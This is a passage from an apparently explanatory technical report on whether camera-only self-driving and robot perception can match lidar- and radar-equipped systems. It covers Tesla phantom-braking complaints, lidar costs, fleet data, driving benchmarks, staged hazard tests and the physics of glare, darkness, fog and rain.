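After the change, more Tesla owners reported "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints to NHTSA in three months (about 36 a month), compared with 34 in the previous 22 months (about 1.5 a month), according to the AI Incident Database. Owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars also reported more of it, especially after the May 2021 update to camera-only software, according to Electrek. Those cars were built with radar, which suggests that the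 software change caused the increase, rather than a fault in newly built cars.

Other events could also have raised the numbers. The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022) noted that in October 2021 Tesla recalled a version of its Full Self-Driving software because it triggered emergency braking for no reason. Publicity about a fault also encourages more owners to report it.

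NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla cars on February 16, 2022, when it had 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, NHTSA 2022). By May it had 758, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA 2022). When it closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, it counted 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports to Tesla, among 695,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, NHTSA 2026). The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions.

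NHTSA wrote that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but also that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and related media reports. Tesla released updates aimed at unexpected braking in February and March 2022, and NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case because of this drop and the low hazard to drivers. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

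If the fall in complaints reflects a real improvement, inadequate processing caused most of the phantom braking, because Tesla reduced it without putting the radar back. Removing radar probably did make the cars worse until the software improved enough to compensate. However, complaints are a poor measure of how often a car brakes without reason. The inquiry covered only cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and owners may stop reporting a fault they have grown used to.

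The complaints also cover only false alarms, not missed obstacles. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but the car will then miss more real obstacles. Judging whether the camera-only software matched the older system overall would require the rate of missed obstacles before and after the change, under the same conditions. Tesla has not published those figures.

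## Whether cheaper sensors lead to better perception through more data

Tesla cut its unexpected braking with software updates and left the sensors alone. Advocates of cameras expect data from customers' cars to keep reducing errors in the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Cameras cost much less than lidar, so a company can put them on many more cars.
2. More cars record more rare events.
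3. Training on those events reduces the processing shortfall, the part of the error that better software could remove.
4. A camera-only system with a large fleet will therefore overtake a multi-sensor system with a small one.

Miller gives the figures that made this argument persuasive in 2019. A Waymo car might then have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Waymo had about 10 million miles of automated driving data, and Tesla had more than a billion miles from cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

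### What lidar costs now

Velodyne's HDL-64E, an early US lidar, cost more than $75,000 in 2007, according to Miller. By 2020 the company's automotive units cost about $500 at production volumes. Prices have since fallen further, mostly in China. *激光雷达半年考“交卷”* (刘, 2026) gives average prices for car lidars from two Chinese manufacturers, Seyond and Hesai. From July to September 2026, Hesai's lidar product revenue was 973.5 million yuan from 729,673 units, or 1,334 yuan each, down from 1,790 yuan a year earlier (禾赛科技, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). The table converts yuan at the 2026 rate of 6.7 to the dollar.

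| Period | Lidar | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Velodyne HDL-64E | Over $75,000 |
| 2020 | Velodyne automotive units | About $500 |
| 2024 | Seyond, for cars | $662 |
| 2024 | Hesai, for cars | About $580 |
| 2025 | Seyond, for cars | $443 |
| 2025 | Hesai, for cars | About $270 |
| July–September 2026 | Hesai, for cars and robots | $199 |

The averages mix expensive long-range lidars with cheap short-range ones, so a good forward-facing lidar may cost more than $199. At $199, one lidar costs about 0.5% of the price of a $40,000 car. Some new Chinese models carry four or six lidars, and four would cost about 2% of the car's price.

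Besides buying a sensor, a carmaker has to pay to mount, wire, calibrate and clean it, and to replace it when it fails. Cheap units can also add costs. *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026) describes a recall after a variation in a supplier's manufacturing process may have damaged a power chip inside the lidars, which could switch off the cars' driver assistance. Industry experts quoted in the article warned that manufacturers under price pressure tend to cut testing first.

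Carmakers are still buying lidar in large numbers. Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million units were fitted to Chinese passenger cars in the first four months of 2026, compared with about 2.75 million in all of 2025. The lidar maker Hesai has won an order from Wuling, which makes inexpensive, high-volume cars.

This weakens the first step considerably. A car with lidar also has cameras, so it records the same video as a camera-only car, plus measured distances that can serve as training labels. However, each company can normally use only its own customers' data, and Tesla has a head start of several years.

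Lidar prices were also never the only reason for Tesla's lead in miles driven. Tesla's customers drive the cars they buy, while Waymo runs a taxi service with about 4,500 cars. Waymo would still have had a small fleet if it had dropped lidar in 2019.

### How a fleet finds useful clips

More driving data improves perception of the rarest events, because a small fleet may have no examples of them to learn from. Suppose a hazard, such as a mattress sliding off a truck, occurs once in every 10 million miles. A company with 10 million miles of driving will have encountered it once on average, and one with a billion miles about 100 times.

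But a car cannot upload everything it records. If compressed video takes 10 megabits per second per camera, eight cameras produce 36 gigabytes an hour. A million cars driving an hour a day would produce 36 petabytes daily, nearly all of it uneventful. Software in the car therefore has to select the few seconds worth uploading.

Tesla's triggers do part of this work by flagging likely mistakes. Karpathy called the cycle of collecting, labelling and retraining a "data engine". According to Miller, it also let engineers search the fleet for more examples of a situation that the system handled badly. For example, if the network mistook a bicycle on a car's rear rack for a cyclist, engineers would collect clips of bicycles on racks from the fleet, label each bicycle as part of the car, and retrain the network.

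Other carmakers have copied the idea. Rivian, a US electric carmaker, said at its Autonomy and AI Day in December 2025 that a "data policy" in its cars picks out important and interesting events. It trains a large model on these events, then distils it by training a smaller model, which fits in the car, to imitate it. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, trains on 10- to 30-second clips from customers' cars, according to InsideEVs' *Why Xpeng Is Taking Tesla's Controversial Approach To Autonomy*.

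The share of driving selected for training is tiny. Tesla's 2021 dataset of one million ten-second videos comes to about 2,800 hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, so the dataset would be one hour in every 12,000. The number of miles a fleet has driven is therefore a poor measure of how much its network has learned, which depends on how well the company searches those miles for useful examples.

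The most important examples are the hardest to find. If every camera misses a dark object on an unlit road, their outputs agree, so no trigger fires unless the driver brakes or swerves. If the triggers caught only 5 of the 100 sliding mattresses, the billion-mile fleet would have five examples. A lidar in the same car could flag some of the ones the triggers missed, and Tesla once used radar this way.

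The clips also need correct labels. Miller points out that Tesla has more data than people can practically process, and that each new kind of scene requires collecting data, labelling it and retraining. Automatic labelling removes much of that work, but it is least reliable for objects that rarely appear in the labelling networks' training data.

A company may also be able to get rare scenes without a fleet. An XPeng executive presents simulated scenes as an alternative to fleet data in KrASIA's *Xpeng reframes autonomous driving as AI deployment in the physical world*. Simulation can quickly produce many examples of a rare hazard, such as a mattress sliding on the road, but it contains only the hazards that someone thought of or that a generative model can produce.

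### How much driving models improve with data

In language models, error falls along a predictable curve as developers increase data, model size and computation together. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Waymo's driving models behave the same way. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They sampled 30-second segments from nearly 6 million drives, removing duplicates and favouring varied scenes.

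Each network received five seconds of history: the position, size and speed of surrounding road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The loss was higher when the network had given a low probability to what they actually did. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and fitted the results to

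L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. E is a lower limit that neither a larger network nor more data can reduce.

For a given amount of computation C, they looked for the combination of N and D with the lowest loss and found

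N ∝ C^0.63,  D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best driving network has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, it is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest that driving networks may need more data to learn uncommon situations, which supports collecting more of it.

Better predictions also led to better simulated driving. The researchers adapted the networks to drive a car through 30-second simulations and counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computation used in training rose.

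The loss, however, was already levelling off. A curve with a constant floor fitted the results much better than one that falls towards zero. The researchers could not tell whether they were near the true floor, which exists because nobody can fully predict what other people will do. They listed other possible causes of the levelling off, including the dataset's limited size and detail lost between the perception software and the prediction network.

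The study supports step 3 only indirectly. Its networks processed no images and started from a list of objects that Waymo's perception software had produced, so it measured how data improve prediction and planning, not perception. It also needed only 5.6 million miles, fewer than Waymo had collected by 2019, so a small fleet was enough to produce the whole curve. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports a similar result on Waymo's public motion data, where larger networks did significantly better as long as they had enough examples, but this result also concerns motion.

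The best figures on how more data improves perception come from VGGT-Ω, the network that reconstructs a scene from images in one pass. Training it on a thousand times as much data cut the error of its 3D points to about a quarter, so each tenfold increase removed roughly a third of the error. At that rate, a company with a hundred times as much useful data as its rival would get about 60% less error. More data also helps networks that use lidar. EFFOcc's lidar-only network scored about 9 points higher on Waymo's driving data when trained on five times as many scenes.

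A hypothetical example shows when having more data can compensate for a missing sensor. Suppose a camera-only system has an error of 10%, with 2 points due to the limits of its sensors and 8 due to imperfect processing. A multi-sensor system has the same processing error but only 1 point from its sensors, so its total error is 9%. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in data halves the processing error.

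| Useful data | Camera-only | Multi-sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 9% |
| 10× | 6% | 5% |
| 100× | 4% | 3% |
| 1,000× | 3% | 2% |

A camera-only company with ten times as much data as its multi-sensor rival has a lower error rate, 6% against 9%. If both have the same amount of data, the multi-sensor system has the lower error rate at every scale. Its relative advantage grows with scale because the sensing limit accounts for an increasing share of the remaining error.

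Step 4 therefore depends on a large difference in useful data, and lidar at $199 no longer creates one. Suppose adding four lidars raises the price of a car by 2%, and this reduces sales by 6%. At the rate measured for VGGT-Ω, 6% less data would raise the error by about 1% of its value. The lidars' distance measurements would probably reduce the error by more than that.

### What manufacturers chose, and the reasons they gave

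Waymo says its sixth-generation system benefits from five years of falling lidar prices, "especially as affordable lidar increasingly appears in consumer vehicles". Using fewer sensors and moving more of the processing onto its own chips also cut costs. Waymo says the new cameras outperform the old set, and it is preparing a factory to build tens of thousands of cars a year.

Rivian accepts the argument about data but is still adding lidar. Its current cars have cameras and radar. InsideEVs reported that lidar would reach Rivian's new R2 at the end of 2026, several months after production began. Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads electrical hardware at Rivian, attributed the decision to improvements in lidar's cost, performance and design, according to Fortune (2025). She called cameras "the main workhorse" and said radar and lidar were critical for unusual cases. Her colleague James Philbin said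 cameras can handle most tasks "most of the time" but full autonomy has to work on a moonless night, in snow and in fog, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Rivian Shows Why All Autonomous Vehicles Should Have Lidar*.

XPeng put lidar in its cars in 2020, but in October 2024 it presented the P7+, a sedan without it. TechNode (2024) linked the car to a 25% cut in manufacturing costs. Candice Yuan, a senior director in XPeng's self-driving division, said in September 2025 that lidar data "can't contribute to the AI system", InsideEVs reported. This is wrong as a general claim, since networks that use lidar score higher on the occupancy benchmarks. It may be true of XPeng's own software, which learns from customers' video.

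XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, repeated in May 2026 that cars no longer need lidar, although its share is rising among Chinese models priced above 150,000 yuan (about $22,000). Liu Xianming, who heads XPeng's AI work, was more cautious and said the need for lidar depends on each manufacturer's technical approach, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*. In June a vice president pointed out that China's safety requirements for automated driving do not mention lidar, as Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) reports, so manufacturers can still choose whether to use it.

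These are commercial judgements by companies defending their own products. They show which costs the companies care about, but not whose cars perceive better.

XPeng's humanoid robot, IRON, shows that the price of sensors can matter less than the difficulty of making them work together. *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案* (何 and 焦, 2026) quotes unnamed insiders who said that the company first replaced lidar with depth cameras, which measure distance at short range, and then removed those too in the second half of 2026. Ordinary cameras were cheaper, at an estimated 810 yuan each against 2,025 for a depth camera and 2,560 for a lidar. Readings from different sensors also kept conflicting. An employee added that aligning several sensors is manageable on one demonstration robot but causes a lot of trouble in mass production, where every unit differs slightly.

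According to the article, the most important reason for using only ordinary cameras was that XPeng's model would improve faster as data accumulate. Simulating colour images for training takes more computing power than simulating depth, but XPeng can supply it more easily than most. It has a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips for its robots alone, while most Chinese companies developing AI for robots have between a few hundred and a few thousand. Most other makers of humanoid robots had chosen differently. In a 2025 survey by the Chinese brokerage Sinolink Securities, 30 of 41 robot models used several types of sensor.

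## Camera-only and multi-sensor systems in the same tests

Tests that give every system the same data and task are better evidence than manufacturers' choices of sensors. Most of these tests take place in ordinary light and weather, where cameras should do best.

### Detection scores on nuScenes

Published comparisons can make the gap between camera-only and fusion detectors look more than three times too large. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a camera-lidar detector designed mainly to cope with degraded sensor data. The paper reports an mAP of 71.1% for this detector on the nuScenes validation scenes and 37.0% for the camera-only detector PETR. But PETR dates from 2022, and the other camera-only detectors in the comparison are no newer.

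The table shows strong results from several years on the nuScenes test set. They come from that comparison, the one in *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and *MambaFusion* (2026).

| Year | Cameras only | mAP | Cameras and lidar | mAP | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FCOS3D | 35.8% | PointAugmenting | 66.8% | 31.0 |
| 2022 | BEVStereo | 52.5% | DeepInteraction | 70.8% | 18.3 |
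| 2023 | StreamPETR | 62.0% | CMT | 72.0% | 10.0 |
| 2024 | RayDN | 63.1% | MV2DFusion | 74.5% | 11.4 |
| 2026 | PQR3D | 64.9% | MambaFusion | 74.7% | 9.8 |

The gap shrank from 31 points to 10 in two years and has stayed near 10 since. The recordings have not changed since 2019, so the whole gain came from better processing. StreamPETR, for example, rose from 55.0% to 62.0% mostly because its developers gave it a larger image network. Fused networks also gained 8 points over the period, so their processing had room to improve too.

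The newest camera-only score slightly overstates what a car could do, because PQR3D uses images recorded after the moment it is describing, which a moving car does not have. RoPETR-e, from 2025, reaches 64.8% without future images, but it averages its predictions over several altered copies of each image, which takes extra computing time. RayDN uses neither technique and scores 11.6 points below MambaFusion.

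Camera-only networks have roughly caught up with the lidar-only networks of 2022, when TransFusion-L scored 65.5%. Newer lidar-only networks such as LION (2024) score about 70%. A better lidar than the 32-beam unit on the nuScenes cars would probably widen the gap.

The gap is smaller on the broader NDS, where PQR3D scores 71.6% and MambaFusion 77.2%. The errors listed in *MambaFusion* give an NDS of 76.3%, which would narrow the gap further. PQR3D's average position error is 0.38 metres, against 0.25 for MambaFusion, but its heading and speed errors are lower. RoPETR-e also has lower heading and speed errors than MambaFusion, without using future images. Most of the difference therefore comes from finding objects and placing them accurately.

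### Distance errors in detection

The position errors understate how badly cameras sometimes misplace objects. nuScenes calculates them only for boxes centred within 2 metres of a real object's centre, and counts any other box as a miss. A 5% distance error reaches 2 metres at a range of 40 metres. The benchmark also leaves out distant objects, and it scores traffic cones and barriers only within 30 metres, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains.

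In 2022, Wei-Chih Hung and colleagues at Waymo measured how much of the gap between camera-based and lidar-based detectors comes from errors in estimating distance. Their score allows errors along the line of sight, up to a fixed percentage of the object's distance. With a tolerance of 10%, or 5 metres for an object 50 metres away, the best camera-based detectors outscored popular lidar-based ones. The camera-based detectors were finding the objects but placing them too near or too far away.

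A tolerance of 5 metres might be acceptable for a car 50 metres ahead in slow traffic, but it would be far too loose for parking. Whether the remaining distance errors matter depends on how the car uses the distance estimates, so researchers also test how well the systems drive.

### Replayed drives and closed-loop simulation

NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, replays about 120 hours of recorded city driving. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), each scene comes with images from eight cameras and a point cloud from five lidars. The network plans a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulator moves the car along it while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

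PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin before any collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, while one that leaves the drivable surface scores zero. Benchmarks usually report the average score multiplied by 100.

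Replay takes little compute and uses real images, but it tests each plan separately, starting from the human driver's position, so a network's errors never build up. In closed-loop simulation, the network's own decisions determine its next inputs. A network that drifts 20 centimetres toward the kerb every second would be 2 metres off course after ten seconds. Other road users can also react to the car. However, software has to generate the sensor data, and simulated images and lidar points differ from real ones.

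The second version of NAVSIM lies between the two. It scores the network on the recorded scene and then on synthetic images from positions the car might reach after leaving the recorded path (*SV-WAM*, 2026).

### Driving with and without lidar

The cleanest test is to score one network with and without its lidar. Daniel Dauner and colleagues, who introduced NAVSIM in 2024, did this with TransFuser, which combines cameras and lidar. It scored 84.0 with lidar and 83.8 without.

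The gap between the two designs was much larger in closed-loop simulation than on NAVSIM. The earlier TransFuser paper compared them in CARLA, a driving simulator, on long routes through dense traffic. The fused network scored about 47 out of 100 and the camera-only version about 37, though results vary by several points between runs.

Newer networks make it harder to isolate the effect of the sensors. Among the published NAVSIM scores listed in *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the highest for a system with cameras and lidar is 93.5. Two camera-only systems scored higher, *RAP* (2025) with 93.8 and TerraTransfer++ with 95.5, and the human drivers scored 94.8. But these systems differ in size, training data and method, so their scores do not show that removing lidar helps. TerraTransfer++ learned to drive in a simulator where copies of one network controlled all the vehicles,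 for 2.4 billion kilometres in total. Its higher score probably comes more from that training than from its sensors.

Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests on 220 short routes in CARLA. In 2025 the camera-only SimLingo scored about 85, level with TransFuser++, which also uses lidar. Later that year TFv6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, scored about 95. Its developers attributed much of the gain to better training examples. The simulated driver that produced the examples had been reacting to vehicles the network could not see, and the developers removed many such cases.

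Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark supplies no lidar, so it cannot show whether camera-only systems outperform those with lidar. In the task *RAP* describes, a network plans the next five seconds of driving from four seconds of images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and its route. The ranking depends on human judgements of the plans.

Waymo has also built a camera-only driving model, EMMA, which it presented in October 2024. EMMA is a version of Google's Gemini model adapted to plan a path from camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. It can also output 3D boxes and road layouts as text. On nuScenes, its paths were closer to those of human drivers than any earlier method's, and on Waymo's own recordings it detected vehicles more precisely than earlier camera-only networks.

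However, staying close to a human driver's path is a weak test of perception. In 2023, a small network built by Baidu researchers matched camera-based planners on the nuScenes version of this test using only the car's own motion and a route instruction, without any images. Waymo listed the lack of lidar and radar, short memory and heavy computing needs among EMMA's limitations. EMMA shows how much a general model can learn to do with images, but Waymo did not test the same model with lidar.

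### Why a detection gap can shrink in planning

Many detection errors do not change what the car should do. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop for an obstacle 40 metres ahead, it must brake at v² / 2d = 1.25 metres per second squared. If the network places the obstacle at 42 metres, the calculated braking is 1.19. The car also re-estimates the distance several times a second, and the estimates improve as it gets closer. Misplacing a parked car by 2 metres lowers the detection score just as much when it is in a side street as when it is in the car's path.

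Errors in estimated distance matter more at higher speeds and longer distances. A car travelling at 30 metres per second must brake at 4.5 metres per second squared to stop within 100 metres. If the network estimates the distance at 125 metres, the car will plan to brake at only 3.6. NAVSIM's city driving includes few such cases.

Researchers can also replace perception with perfect knowledge of the scene, which gives a rough ceiling on what any additional sensor could contribute. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 87.9 for a planner given the true positions of everything, against 84.0 for the best sensor-based network it lists. Xiong and colleagues report 95.9 for their planner with perfect knowledge and 95.5 for the camera version. On a harder set of scenes with a stricter score, the camera version reached 59.4 and the planner with perfect knowledge reached 62.1, or 65.6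 when it predicted other drivers' movements better. The planner with perfect knowledge also chose the best of 16 candidate paths, while the camera version produced only one.

They also tested both in closed loop on HUGSim, which turns real recordings into photorealistic 3D scenes. Over 436 scenarios, the camera version scored 97.5% as high as the planner with perfect knowledge, but its training had included some images rendered from the test scenes. When trained without these images, it scored 0.574 on the nuScenes scenes, compared with 0.645 for a network trained the same way on perfect scene data. Part of that 11% loss comes from the difference between real and rendered images.

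The loss depends heavily on how the perception and planning software fit together. When Xiong and colleagues used a separate network to detect objects and lanes in the images and passed the results to the original planner, the score fell to 0.361, because that planner had learned from exact positions and handled small errors poorly. The version that scored 0.574 had learned to produce good decisions directly from images. The difference supports the claim that processing matters a great deal, and it means that detection scores alone are a poor guide to how well a car will drive.

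Systems with equal planning scores could still differ in safety. Xiong and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one collision in about 16,000 hours. At that rate, 120 hours of driving would include less than a hundredth of a collision on average. NAVSIM's designers chose the more demanding scenes, but the benchmark is still too small to show whether lidar prevents one crash in a million miles.

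### Dongchedi's hazard tests

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi staged hazards for 36 production cars with driver-assistance systems, on a real highway that it had closed for the purpose. In six scenarios, the cars met:

- a stopped car that appeared when the vehicle ahead swerved away
- roadworks in their lane
- roadworks at night beside a truck that stuck out into the lane
- an unlit, apparently crashed car at night
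- a vehicle merging aggressively
- a model boar crossing the road

Twenty-six of the cars then faced nine city scenarios, including children running into the road and scooters changing lanes. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the total passes. The results for individual models come from Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), InsideEVs, and Luo's *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025).

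| | Highway | City |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | 44 of 183 (24%) | 103 of 233 (44%) |
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Best result from another brand | 3 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The camera-only Teslas did better on the highway than any car with lidar. The Model X was the only car to avoid the boar, and the Leapmotor C10 drove into the truck at night despite its lidar. But XPeng's P7+, which also has no lidar, was among the least reliable cars, according to TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025).

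Tesla's lead was smaller in the city. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that the Luxeed R7 and Avatr 12, which both use Huawei's driver-assistance system, placed second and third, and the Model 3 finished behind several rivals. Avatr's and Aito's brand averages were about the same as Tesla's.

Each car attempted each scenario only once, so chance could have a large effect on the results. A car with a two-in-three chance of passing each scenario has a 35% chance of passing five or six of the six and a 32% chance of passing three or fewer, so the gap between Tesla and the next-best cars could be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Tesla and the average car. At the overall pass rate of 24%, a car would pass at least five scenarios in only about one of every 260 sets of six, and two Teslas did so.

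Critics complained that speeds and following distances differed between models, which matters greatly when a stopped car suddenly appears. Some alleged that testers had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors. Not every car attempted every highway scenario, partly because some were damaged. The Mercedes, for example, lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. All the tests took place in good weather, and the city tests in daylight. Dongchedi replied that conditions were standardised, and that the results described only these scenarios and were not a ranking.

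The tests compared whole products, not just sensors. Many cars tried to swerve before braking, even with traffic beside them. Xiaomi's SU7 began to brake for the stopped car, let off and braked again too late, so it had evidently detected something. The Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down enough. Aito's top model, the M9, failed the truck scenario that its cheaper M7 passed. These results are good evidence that software can matter more than lidar in clear conditions, but they do not show how the same Tesla would have done with lidar added.

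Official safety ratings are even less useful for comparing camera-only and multi-sensor systems, because the rated functions may not use a car's lidar. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety organisation, reports that the lidar on Volvo's EX90 played no part in the car's assessed safety, and that the EX90's results were very similar to those of the Polestar 3, which Euro NCAP had tested without lidar.

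### Depth cameras and glass

Robots that handle objects work at distances where inferring depth is much easier. For two cameras 5 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 600 pixels and a matching error of a quarter pixel, the triangulation formula gives a depth error of 2 millimetres at half a metre.

Many robots instead carry depth cameras that emit infrared light. Some measure how long the light takes to return, as a lidar does. Others project a pattern of dots and triangulate depth from where the dots appear. Both kinds fail on glass because much of the light passes through it and returns from the table behind. Polished metal reflects the light away from the camera. The depth map then has a hole where the object stands, or shows the table instead.

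An ordinary image still contains evidence of the glass, such as its outline, its highlights and the way it distorts the background. In 2021, Thomas Kollar, Michael Laskey and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a network could use such evidence. They compared SimNet, a network that learned to match pairs of ordinary images, with one that used a colour and depth camera. Home robots picked up most of the easy objects with either network. With hard objects, such as transparent ones, the robots succeeded 35% of the time with the depth-camera network and 95% with SimNet.

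This is probably the clearest case of inferred depth outperforming measured depth, since the test counted successful grasps with the same robots. But the sensors account for part of the result. Visible light carries information about the surface of a glass that the infrared signal mostly lacks, so ordinary cameras may have allowed a lower minimum error on this task.

Combining learned perception with a depth camera can also work. ClearGrasp, which researchers at Google and elsewhere presented in 2019, used a colour image to find transparent objects and reconstruct their surfaces, and kept the depth camera's readings for everything else. This raised a robot's success rate at picking up transparent objects with a two-fingered gripper from 12% to more than 70%.

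Simulation makes this kind of learning possible because it provides the exact distance to every surface, including glass, for which a real depth sensor cannot supply correct training labels. SimNet trained only on simulated images. The first version of FoundationStereo, the Nvidia network that had the lowest errors on the KITScenes driving data, trained on about a million simulated image pairs and a much smaller set of real ones. It also built on a single-image depth network trained largely on real photographs. FoundationStereo accepts the infrared image pairs that some depth cameras record, so a robot can keep its camera and replace only the software that calculates depth.

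Nvidia's researchers acknowledged that their training data contained few transparent objects and that the network took 0.7 seconds to process each image pair on a data-centre chip. That is too slow for a robot hand reacting to a moving object, but the company has since developed a much faster version.

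## Glare, darkness, fog, rain and snow

Cameras have come closest to lidar in daylight and dry weather. Bad light and bad weather weaken the signal, which raises the lowest error that any software could achieve. They also make the data differ from what a network was trained on, so the network falls further short of that limit.

### Glare and darkness

A camera pixel collects electrons freed by light and can hold only a limited number. If it holds up to 20,000 and the electronics add a random error of about 4 electrons, it can measure brightnesses that differ by a factor of up to 5,000 in one exposure. A low sun above a shaded road exceeds that range many times over, so the pixels around the sun fill up and all give the same reading, whatever is in front of them. Automotive cameras widen the range by combining short and long exposures, but moving objects shift between the exposures.

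Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windshield, spreading haze over the rest of the image. Light arrives at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, its count varies by about √N. If the haze is three times as bright as the background, the pixel collects four times as many electrons and its random variation doubles. Software can subtract the average haze but not the extra variation, so objects stand out half as clearly from the noise.

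At night, cameras collect too little light. A pedestrian might be 20% darker than the road behind. By day, a pixel might collect 10,000 electrons with random noise of 1%, so the difference is obvious. On an unlit road it might collect 25 electrons with noise of 20%, which is as large as the difference. Software can still detect the pedestrian by averaging pixels. For a person at 100 metres who covers about 285 pixels, averaging makes the difference 17 times the noise (√285), but it removes the detail that would show legs or a bicycle.

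A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image more when the car is moving. At a speed of 30 metres per second, a car's camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears a signpost 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side across 10 pixels.

Lidar and radar send out their own signal, so darkness does not weaken them. Lidar works slightly better in the dark, because sunlight adds noise to its detector.

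### A pedestrian in fog

Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light coming from an object and replaces it with scattered daylight. Contrast, the relative difference in brightness between an object and its background, therefore falls exponentially with distance:

C(Z) = C₀·e^(−βZ)

Here C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β depends on how dense the fog is. Visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, so β ≈ 3/V.

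In fog with a visibility of 100 metres (β = 0.03), a pedestrian in dark clothes whose contrast is 50% in clear air would have a contrast of 11% at 50 metres and 2.5% at 100 metres. The table compares these values with a random variation of 1% per pixel.

| Distance | Contrast | Contrast relative to noise, one pixel | Contrast relative to noise, averaged over the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 11% | 11 | 380 |
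| 100 m | 2.5% | 2.5 | 42 |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 0.12 | 1 |

At 100 metres, a human driver would barely notice the pedestrian, but the image contains plenty of evidence for a good network to detect them. At 200 metres, even perfect averaging leaves a signal no stronger than the noise, and software that restores the contrast amplifies the noise equally. Raising the signal to five times the noise would take more than 20 times as much light. Real fog is also patchy, which makes faint objects even harder to detect.

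Lidar performs worse in this example. Its pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies the echo by e^(−2βZ), in addition to the usual loss with the square of the distance. At 50 metres, 5% of the clear-air echo remains, and at 100 metres, 0.25%. A lidar that can just detect a dark target at 200 metres in clear air would detect it only within about 48 metres in this fog. Droplets close to the sensor also return echoes. In daytime fog, a camera can therefore detect a person farther away than lidar can. At night a camera depends on headlights, whose light also crosses the fog twice and scatters back into the lens.

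### Radar, rain and snow

A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, several hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Lidar's wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimetre, smaller than the droplets, so they scatter its light strongly. Rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour weakens the radar signal by about 10 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 100 metres away loses a little over a third of its strength.

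Radar's long wavelength also makes its image coarse. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by its width. An antenna 15 centimetres wide resolves about 1.5 degrees, and it would have to be more than 2 metres wide to match a lidar's 0.1 degrees.

In rain and snow, drops on the lens distort the image, wet roads mirror headlights, and snowflakes hide objects from the camera and return false lidar echoes. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes radar as inherently resilient to poor visibility, and lidar as subject to scattering and weakened echoes in rain and fog. *MetricAnything* (2026) reports test drives in rain and fog where the lidar produced many false points or lost critical objects completely. The developers used a network to repair the resulting depth maps, but they show the results only in pictures and give no error figures.

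### Tests with simulated weather

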